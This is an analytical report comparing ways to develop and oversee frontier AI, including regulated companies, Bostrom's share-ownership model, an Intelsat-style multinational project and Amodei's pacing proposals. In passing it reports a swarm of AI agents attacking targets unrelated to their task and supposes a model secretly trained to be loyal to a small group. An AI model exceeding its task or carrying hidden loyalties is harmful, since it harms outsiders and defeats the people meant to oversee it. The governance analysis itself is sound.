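# Consortium, cooperative, federated and decentralized designs for developing and overseeing frontier AI

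## What the designs are and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build most of these models, and each company owns its models and sets most of its own rules. Governments, researchers and some of the companies have proposed other arrangements: a project that several countries own together, a network that belongs to its members, an industry body that polices the firms that fund it, standards bodies and open-source foundations, and training networks with no central owner.

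### What a frontier developer controls

Few organizations can afford the computing power needed to build a frontier model. One laboratory has committed $250 billion to future purchases from a single cloud provider (Stanger, 2026, *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*). Training produces a set of numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so most leading developers guard them and sell access to the model over the internet. The developer also employs the people who know how to train the next model and decides who may use the current one.

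Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes a range of options for that last decision, from a hosted service, through release to approved parties under contract, to weights that anyone may download, and observes that a single developer makes the choice. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its most capable model to some 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private firm decided alone.

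Safety work inside a company rests on the same authority, because a company that assigns a safety task to a team can also disband that team. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes who did what under the approach to frontier risk that OpenAI published in 2023. OpenAI's own staff filtered the training data, prepared for catastrophic risks and watched for abuse after release. Outside testers probed the models, and OpenAI shared a deployment safety board with Microsoft. OpenAI assigned research on aligning superintelligent systems to a "Superalignment" team, which it has since disbanded.

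Three American companies make the highest-scoring models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on November 17, 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The same two models top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Models with public weights trail. In early November, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026).

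Critics such as Stanger want control shared because the people who depend on these systems have no vote in how they work and cannot easily switch. A user can't move the history built up with one company's model to a rival's. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticizes shared control, asking which community would govern a community-owned system, who would pay for its computers, and what would stop an organized minority from running it. The designs below address these problems in different ways, and some do so badly.

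### Building frontier AI and overseeing those who build it

Sharing control can mean building the models jointly, or jointly setting and enforcing rules for whoever builds them. Proposals often blur the two, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, separates them. One category (research, development and diffusion) covers safety research, scientific consensus on risks, developing frontier models and spreading access to them. The other (rulemaking and enforcement) covers setting standards, helping others implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

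They then match these functions to different institutions. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would develop models or distribute access to them, and would have to manage technology with both civil and military uses. An "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set standards, somewhat as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel, and would have to persuade states to join and then keep up with a fast-moving field. They list joint development of frontier AI as only a "maybe" for achieving safe development and use, but safety standards as a "yes".

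Overseeing frontier AI and building it jointly require very different resources. An overseer needs inspectors, access and some power to punish, but no chips of its own. A joint builder needs everything a frontier company has. Somebody must still oversee it, because shared ownership does not by itself remove the temptation to skip a test when a rival is ahead.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal framework, is a design for oversight. So is the standards body that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 on the model of FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Stanger objects that such a body would test models but leave the companies' structure alone, so that even if a model passed every test, the public would still have no way to opt out and no say. This is true, but it is an objection to the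 choice of task, because tests for dangers such as bioweapons knowledge are not meant to redistribute ownership.

### The designs

The baseline is the separate company under public regulation. Investors own it, managers run it, and the state sets outer limits.

A consortium is a joint project in which several organizations or states pool money and share control. The satellite operator Intelsat is a commonly cited precedent. An AI consortium would itself own the chips and the model weights.

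Member-owned networks draw on two older forms. The people who use, supply or work in a cooperative also own and govern it. In a federation, independent organizations keep their own operations but accept common rules and a common decision-making body. Early Visa was both, since its member banks owned the card system together while competing for customers.

An industry funds a self-regulatory organization to write and enforce rules for its members, often under a public agency's supervision. FINRA is one, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be another. Such a body oversees its members' work but does not develop AI itself.

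A standards body agrees on technical specifications that others adopt, usually by choice. An open-source foundation is a nonprofit that manages the trademarks, money and rules of a software project whose code anyone may copy. Dissenters can fork the project by copying the code and continuing it under separate control.

Decentralized training means training one model on computers that belong to many parties and communicate over the internet. Some of these networks are permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the protocol can join without approval.

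Five questions distinguish the designs. The answers describe each design's usual form, but a charter or treaty can differ on any of them. "Weighted voting" means votes count in proportion to members' shares, usage or holdings.

| Design | Who owns the assets? | Who votes, and how? | Who can be expelled? | Who can leave with a copy? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate company | Its investors | Shareholders, by shares held | Staff and customers | No one, unless the company publishes the weights | The company, and regulators where the law provides |
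| Joint project | The project, on behalf of its member states | Member governments, often by weighted voting | A member in breach, if the treaty allows it | Whoever the treaty names | The project's inspectors and the other members |
| Member-owned network | Members own the shared system and, separately, their own businesses | Members, equally or by weighted voting | A member that breaks the rules | A leaver keeps its own business but loses the shared system | The network's central staff |
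| Self-regulatory organization | Each firm owns its own models | Member firms, often alongside public representatives | A member firm, which matters most where the law requires membership | The question does not arise, as the body holds no model | The body's examiners, under a public agency |
| Standards body | The body owns the specification, and adopters own their products | Participants, by consensus or ballot | Rarely anyone | Anyone may apply a published specification | Adopters themselves, or outside certifiers |
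| Open-source foundation | The foundation holds trademarks and funds, and everyone may use the code | Directors and maintainers | Contributors, who lose their role but not the code | Anyone, by forking | Maintainers check the code, and hardly anyone checks its use |
| Decentralized training network | Participants own the computers, and the weights may be public | Token holders by weighted voting, or the founding team | In a permissionless network, no one for good, though the protocol can withhold payment | Anyone, if the weights are public | Automatic checks in the protocol |

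AI differs most from older institutions on the question about copies. A country that left a satellite consortium could not take a satellite with it, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. Letting members leave with a copy makes it harder for a dominant member to exploit the rest, but it also lets a member that dislikes a safety rule leave and run the model without it. Members who can't take a copy have paid for something that others control. Garrido-Merchán writes that pooled computing whose resulting weights stay closed "has redistributed effort without redistributing power".

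### Hansmann: shared ownership and divergent interests

The legal scholar Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, defines a firm's owners as the people who hold both the right to control it and the right to its net earnings. They nearly always deal with the firm in some other way too, as lenders, workers, suppliers or customers; Hansmann calls all of these its patrons. An ordinary company is, on this view, a cooperative of the people who supply its capital. Which class of patrons should own a firm? Hansmann's answer is the class *j* for which this sum is smallest:

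*O*(*j*) + Σ *C*(*i*, *j*), added up over every class of patrons *i*

Here *O*(*j*) is the cost of ownership when class *j* owns the firm, and *C*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of contracting between class *i* and a firm that *j* owns.

Contracting costs are high when a firm can exploit its patrons because it has a monopoly, they have invested too much to switch, or they cannot judge what they are buying. Ownership costs include bearing risk, supervising managers and making collective decisions. Hansmann thinks collective decisions are a major cost. Owners must inform one another, argue and form coalitions, and the outcome may favor whoever controls the agenda. These costs rise as the owners' interests diverge. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop so that all their members want the same thing, even though handling several would save money and spread risk. Firms with two or three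 owners are the exception, because a group that small can negotiate its differences. Hansmann admits that systematic evidence on larger numbers of owners is lacking.

AI laboratories seem poorly suited to co-ownership by this standard. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, publishes weights that its American rivals would keep closed, and a firm that is behind has reasons to oppose a delay that the leader could accept. A joint project would also involve governments with rival security interests. A project of two or three close allies should therefore be much easier to run than one with thirty members.

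Customers have a better claim to ownership in one respect, because they are the ones who get locked in. But they are a varied group, from hospitals to hobbyists, and there may be a simpler remedy than shared ownership. American farmers once formed cooperatives to make fertilizer because they could not judge what investor-owned sellers put in it. Investor-owned firms regained the market after quality became observable, partly through federal disclosure rules. Regulation can thus solve some of the problems that lead customers to form cooperatives, and a right to move one's data between AI providers might reduce lock-in.

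Hansmann also argues that co-owners have trouble disciplining one another. Retailers often own their franchise systems jointly, but fast-food restaurants rarely do, probably because a fast-food chain must punish or terminate outlets that let standards slip, and co-owners who expect equal treatment are unwilling to do that to each other. Member-owned AI networks would likely have the same difficulty enforcing safety standards.

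The theory has a large gap when applied to AI, because an arrangement can be efficient for every patron and still be dangerous to everyone else. Hansmann's sum includes only the costs of people who deal with the firm. It leaves out the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model if that victim never dealt with the model's maker.

### Ostrom: many authorities and one shared resource

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Hardin saw two solutions, private property and state control. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented a third in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had governed themselves, sometimes for centuries. Cosmos Institute describes an example near Valencia, where farmers' associations divide the water within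 each canal and a tribunal that meets every Thursday settles disputes between canals. Ostrom used the term "polycentric" for such arrangements, which have several overlapping centers of authority.

The enduring cases had features in common, which Ostrom condensed into eight design principles:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions and match what members take to what they contribute
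- a say for members in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the members
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses
- cheap and quick settlement of disputes
- government recognition of the members' right to organize
- for large systems, several layers of organization, one nested in another

In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) add five conditions that make such governance easier. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions and, according to the paper, few settings meet them all.

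Monitoring should be easy. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on earlier work, calls computing power detectable and quantifiable, but what a laboratory does with its chips is harder to see. Excluding outsiders should be easy too. Denying someone chips is simpler than recalling weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Users should know one another well enough to build trust, which is plausible among a few Californian firms and less so between them and their Chinese competitors. They should also support enforcement. Hassabis's proposal suggests that some do, at least before a rule has imposed any burden on them.

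AI clearly does not meet the remaining condition, a moderate pace of change. Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in the first week of November 2026, and by November 17 two newer models had passed it. Dietz and colleagues report that long-lived local institutions often fail when change is rapid.

A comparison of two fisheries in Maine gives some support to rules that an industry helps to write. Lobster fishers shaped the restrictions on their own catch and largely obeyed them. Crews who caught cod and other groundfish had rules imposed from above, based on models they did not believe, and complied much less. But lobster fishers who cheat damage their own future catch, while much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the industry. AI companies therefore have a weaker reason to be strict with themselves.

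Penalties are another problem. Garrido-Merchán rates existing AI commons (shared pools of data, computing power or models) against the eight principles and finds graduated penalties among the least developed, though the ratings are the author's own judgment. Often the only sanction is exclusion, which Hansmann's point about co-owners implies is the penalty members are least willing to use.

Cosmos Institute draws a narrower lesson from Ostrom. Medical boards, insurers and public purchasers can each set conditions on how their fields use AI, so a laboratory would have to satisfy many authorities instead of capturing one. Polycentric governance is mainly a theory of oversight, because it would leave a few companies in control of building the models.

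### Three tests

Capture means that a body comes to serve one member, faction, industry or state instead of the purpose it was set up for. Decisions in which that party's interests conflicted with the body's purpose are a better test for capture than the composition of its board, because they show which prevailed. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created in 2020 to review its content decisions, had independent members and eventually more than $200 million. In January 2025, Stanger writes, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board.

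A comparison of speed should measure both the time from recognizing a need to making a binding decision and the time to a working product. An overseer can succeed just by making decisions, while a joint builder must also buy chips, hire staff and train a model. Deliberation can be quick. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 citizens how platforms should deal with deepfake scams, and according to Stanger, legislation followed within months.

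Safety discipline is the extent to which participants follow safety rules even when they lose money, time or advantage by doing so. It is best judged from cases where a rule imposed such a loss, by whether the participant complied, whether anyone noticed if it did not, and what happened next. Compliance with a rule that requires no sacrifice provides no evidence of discipline. Anthropic's decision in April to hold back its best model presumably reduced its sales, but no outside body required it, so it shows restraint rather than safety discipline in this sense.

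For most of the designs, the evidence on these tests has to come from older institutions. The comparable cases are few, and they are not a random sample. Institutions that lasted are easier to study because they leave archives and attract scholars, while a cooperative that folded in its second year leaves few records. Advocates also choose which cases to cite. Hassabis compares an AI standards body to FINRA, Stanger compares it to Facebook's Oversight Board, and much of the argument depends on that choice. These cases cannot give a success rate for any design, but they can show how one failed or held up. For example, co-owners in some cases would not expel one of their own, and one can then ask whether AI companies would be in the same position.

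## Separate companies under public regulation

Separate companies are the baseline that every other design has to improve on. They already have chips, staff and investors' money, so work can start without a new treaty or institution. A government also has less reason to excuse a laboratory's failures if it does not own the laboratory. It is fairest to compare the other designs with companies under good public rules, because a legislature could pass such rules without changing who owns the companies.

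One advantage of investor ownership, in Hansmann's theory, is that most shareholders want the same thing from a company, a return on their money, so they rarely need to bargain with each other over what it should do.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), works this position out in detail. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could transform the economy, the labor market and national security. One or more ordinary corporations would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy their shares. The companies would have stronger governance than large firms usually do, for example boards that meet more often and have their own means of internal oversight. The host government would regulate the work and promise not to take the companies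 over. States could add international agreements if they reached any.

An example charter has three classes of shares. All three carry a claim on profits, but each share has 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. Investors from a single country, including a rival of the United States, could hold perhaps 20% of the company. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant portion.

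Bostrom wants to rely on property law because courts, investors and governments already know how it works, while a new institution for AGI would be untested. Wide ownership would give influential people in many countries a reason to defend the company's independence. A rival state that expected a share of the profits might also feel less pressure to race or sabotage the leader.

The industry already partly resembles this model. When Bostrom wrote, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, though insiders held controlling stakes, while OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A stock market listing lets more people invest in a company, but it does not protect their investments from seizure.

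### The Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Some Americans favor a "Manhattan Project for AI", a national program like the one that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom objects that it would exclude everyone outside the United States, about 95.8% of the world's people. Bostrom compares this with share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the population shares an asset equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. For the American project, *p* is 0.042, so the coefficient is about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, which is also very unequal but slightly less so. Taxes on the company and its shareholders would spread the gains further.

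The comparison works better for income than for control. Under the example charter, someone who owned a thousandth of the company's shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, could outvote everyone else if the other shares carried one vote each. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would also like votes to be widely distributed, but founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree to that.

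A "CERN for AI" would be modeled on the European physics laboratory, which its member states fund and run together. Bostrom grants that other powers might find it fairer and more acceptable than an American project. But governments would have to pay for it, and it might not keep pace with companies. It would also have trouble keeping secrets, since its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. Unlike CERN, where physicists have little to hide, an AI project would have to stop anyone from stealing a model before it was safe to release.

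Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's model, because its member countries invested money and expected a return. The main difference is that Bostrom would also let individuals and private firms invest, so that members of the American elite would lose their own money if the US government seized the project. Bostrom concedes that an "Intelsat for AI" might have more legitimacy and that its members might avoid paying American tax on their profits. None of these models, including Bostrom's, would by itself stop a country from running a competing project.

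Bostrom thinks open investment is easier to achieve than the alternatives because it needs no treaty and little public money, and because the people who run and own AI companies would prefer it to nationalization. His argument is convincing for the sale of shares, but the harder parts of the model are as political as a treaty. The United States would have to commit to giving up some of its powers over a strategic industry, ideally in binding law, and rival governments would have to trust that commitment.

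### Amodei's proposals for public rules

Bostrom leaves the content of regulation mostly to governments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more specific. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release, but only because of these dangers and with safeguards against political favoritism. A public agency or government-licensed private organizations could do the testing. Hassabis would give a similar job to an industry-funded body.

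By September Amodei wanted to slow development down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted laboratories to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, as some banks host government supervisors. He also wanted them to agree on common limits, although some agreements between competitors would need government support to be legal.

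Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into an outline for legislation in November. It has five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
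2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, training and internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element goes beyond the June proposal, which covered only releases. This matters because a company can use a model to speed up its own research, or lose control of the model, without releasing it.

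The wait in the fourth element would last 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. It is meant to prevent a chain in which each model quickly builds a better one while people lose track of what is happening. During the wait, however, researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

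Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's AI Futures Project, so they do not confirm each other. But they suggest that the wait alone would gain much less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for. The fifth element would have to provide the rest. Lifland would gain that time by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, but would prefer to pause the research immediately and seek an agreement with China.

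*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. Anthropic has already admitted evaluators and adopted a 14-day wait, so it would have to change less than a newcomer to comply. But the June proposal's threshold would exempt most small models, and evaluators are probably a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

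The plan would also leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying this and agrees. Liability covers harm to outsiders, whom Hansmann's sum omits. It cannot cover a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei does not think liability is enough without regulation.

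Congress has not enacted any of this. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### Rivals as a check on power

Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several should develop AGI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a case for several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note.

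If the United States merged its AI laboratories, the new project would have more resources than any of them has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project could also keep its best models for itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good models or lose customers to a rival that does. Those sales give the rest of society some of AI's power. The project and the White House would probably work closely together, and each would become less independent of the other.

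At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. They might, for example, secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and without rival laboratories, fewer experts would be able to discover it. The founders of a merged project could write safeguards into its charter, such as a rule that lets many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought considers such safeguards less reliable than competition because the project's leaders could later abandon them.

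One advantage of a merger is that it would reduce racing between Western laboratories. A single project would also have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. Pooling American chips might create a lead over China long enough to allow a pause at a dangerous moment, or it might prompt China to pool its own. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

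The argument rests on reasoning rather than historical cases, and it assumes that the rivals stay close in capability. At present they do, since the lead on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands within weeks in November. If one company's models began to improve themselves much faster than the others', its competitors would soon have little means of checking it. Amodei's waiting period might help, because a leader could not immediately use a new model to extend its lead. Competition does not replace evaluators, because rivals cannot see what happens inside one another's laboratories.

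### Foreign control, haste and seizure

Foreign shareholders would have a claim on the profits but little control. The United States can already block a foreign investor from buying a large stake, or limit the investor's voting rights and access to information. It could also forbid a company from selling its best models abroad. A foreign fund might then own part of a company whose products people in the fund's home country could not use. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives, such as an American national project, would give foreigners even less. Their governments could also regulate AI at home, and would gain some leverage if the company built data centers on their territory. This reply works if the alternative is a national project, but it is weaker if the alternative is a treaty that gives each member a vote.

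China is the hardest case. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls that deny China chips and remote access to data centers. Chinese investors in an American laboratory would then profit from a lead that American policy maintains at China's expense. Bostrom does not expect owning shares to persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, but thinks it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

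Competition also rewards haste, because a laboratory that stops to test a model may lose customers to one that does not. Bostrom notes that a leader has less room to pause when others are close behind. Forethought and Amodei reply that competition can also raise standards. When new recruits have chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in adopting it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic still has to race to lead by example, and that this encourages others to race as well.

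Amodei accepts that setting a good example is not enough, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. This is the argument for a law that makes every American laboratory wait, so that none loses ground to another. Such a law would not bind laboratories abroad, so Amodei relies on export controls and Lifland on a deal with China. Anthropic's voluntary steps are modest by comparison. It postponed training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment, which by Lifland's model delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The comparison of safety discipline below considers how well companies keep such promises.

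The host state can still seize the company. A laboratory with enormous profits, few employees and great military value would be a tempting target, and Bostrom suggests several defenses. The company could keep data centers and copies of its model weights abroad. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, and the data centers would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval. No single country could shut the company down, but a large group of them could if the US government broke its promises.

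These defenses have problems. Weights stored in several countries are easier to steal, and Congress seems unlikely to let foreign governments switch off American data centers. Investors have reason to resist confiscation but might welcome a buyout at a high price, which would leave foreign shareholders without votes.

The US government may not need to seize AI companies to gain power over them. Under Amodei's plan, it could block a company's training runs, and an official with that power could use it to extract favors. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rulemaking can keep up with very rapid progress, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company or even a public-private partnership. A closer relationship would leave the company less able to act as a check on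 the government.

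## A joint project owned by several countries

Several governments could jointly own a frontier AI project rather than only supervise AI companies. They would pool money and chips, share ownership of the model weights and, in most versions, stop anyone else from training a frontier model. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the case for this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He argues that a project without serious rivals could slow down when a model looked dangerous. Using it to establish a dictatorship would also be harder than with a national project, because each partner would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards.

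MacAskill favors such a project only tentatively, and worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson's argument against merging American laboratories also applies to a joint project, which would remove the same rivals.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

MacAskill's preferred precedent is Intelsat, the organization that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar trace it to the space race. The Soviet Union put the first man in space in 1961, but the United States led in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T planned a system mainly for rich countries. The Kennedy administration wanted one that also reached poorer countries, to win them over from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite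 Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to build a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares and received satellite service, a return on their capital and free use of the technical data. COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites from outside manufacturers by competitive tender. The first satellite was launched in April 1965. By 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

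The negotiations were quick because the United States invited few countries, kept the United Nations out and put off the hardest questions by calling the agreements interim. In return, it promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system. They also ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition and made it easier for members to set up their own regional systems.

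Intelsat's 1964 treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set a target of basic global coverage by late 1967 and permanent arrangements by January 1970. Coverage came about two years late, and the permanent arrangements came about three years late. Regional satellites and fiber-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over poorer countries, and in 2001 the members privatized the organization.

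Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead will sometimes share control of a strategic technology without much foreign pressure. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations, or the network would have had no one to connect. An AI model can run without foreign help once the chips are in place. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies dominate essential steps in making advanced chips. They concede that AI matters more to the military than satellites did, and that governments have played a smaller part in developing it.

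Intelsat's members also wanted much the same thing, cheap and reliable international communication, and most of its decisions were unanimous. In Hansmann's theory, similar goals make shared ownership easier. It would be harder for governments that disagree about whether to release a model or use it in weapons.

### What the United States could decide alone

Each Intelsat member had votes equal to its quota, which was its percentage share of the investment. The first quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, and the United States had the largest. MacAskill and Hadshar say that its share started at 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Countries that joined later could receive up to 17% of the quotas, and everyone else's shrank in proportion, so the American share could have fallen to 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9%, which would have allowed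 the other members to outvote the United States.

The American quota in the treaty's annex is 61.0%. With that figure, the nineteen quotas add up to exactly 100%, and the floor is 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, close to the stated minimum.

The treaty required members to seek unanimity, and it set voting rules for when they failed to reach it. The table uses the original quotas and counts every founder as voting.

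| Decision | Votes needed | What the United States needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of the votes cast | No votes, but members holding 8.5 had to attend |
| Fourteen important matters | 61.0 + 12.5 = 73.5 | 12.5 votes |
| Satellite type, budgets, contracts and launches, after 60 days without a decision | 61.0 + 8.5 = 69.5 | 8.5 votes |

The United States could block any decision, since the other members had only 39 votes between them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes (3.75, 2.75 and 2.0), so on important matters the United States and these three allies were four votes short and needed some European support. The European members had 30.5 votes and could block a decision on such matters if they voted together. Britain, France and West Germany could not do so by themselves, because their 20.6 votes left the United States enough other partners.

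After 60 days, support from the three non-European allies was exactly enough to approve a satellite or a contractor, so Europe could delay the choice but not prevent it.

Europe's position also weakened as countries joined, because its quotas shrank while the 12.5-vote requirement stayed the same. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, the United States could pass an important decision without any European votes if it had the support of the newcomers, Canada, Australia and Japan. A rule that protects allies at the start can stop protecting them as membership grows, even if no one amends it.

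### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's 2026 design would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to take part.

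The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Countries outside the project that accepted this limit would receive some of the profits, access to certain models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would stop AI-related trade with countries that refused.

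The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that respect the training limit. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Voting power would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as what values a model should have, whether to deploy it and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). How much the vote threshold restrains the United States depends on who else votes.

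| Who votes | American share of the votes | Ordinary decisions | Two-thirds of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the equity | 52% | The United States decides alone | It needs 14.7 points from others |
| All except the 23% for sale | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | The United States decides alone | It has enough alone |
| The nine founders only | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | The United States decides alone | It has enough alone |

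The second row applies before anyone has bought any of the equity on offer, and also if companies buy all of it. The third row applies if, in addition, the 10% for outside countries carries no votes, which seems likely because MacAskill lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership.

The requirement that six founders agree is therefore the main check on the United States. The United States would need the support of five of the other eight, so any four of them could block a major decision. But MacAskill's draft treaty, an appendix to the same note, omits this requirement and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could at first decide alone when to release the weights, and could even amend the treaty alone. Negotiators could easily add the missing clause, and the smaller founders would have good reason to insist on it.

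The United States could block any decision in all of these cases. Countries that joined later would need at least one founder's support to block a decision, even if they bought the entire 23% and also voted the reserved 10%, because the founders' 67% is just over two-thirds.

MacAskill also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is less likely to want that than one leader picked at random. This argument works if the members have similar weight. With 52% of the votes, the United States always casts the median vote, so for ordinary decisions the coalition is no safer than the United States alone. This makes it important to choose carefully which decisions count as major.

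MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks Washington would accept nothing weaker. As with Intelsat, the members would replace it with a permanent agreement, no later than five years after they build AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's European members could wait because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The lead of a country that controls AGI might grow instead, and MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the country would then have less reason to give up votes.

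### Who joins and whom the project excludes

The strictest proposal would give one project a worldwide monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single, highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. The consortium's member states would forbid all other advanced AI development. They would order cloud-computing companies to stop training runs above a set size, check one another's enforcement and restrict chip exports to countries that did not comply.

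The facility would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs that its scientists could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models, and it would stop if the proof failed. If the ban held, the consortium could wait like this without losing ground to competitors, which a company cannot do.

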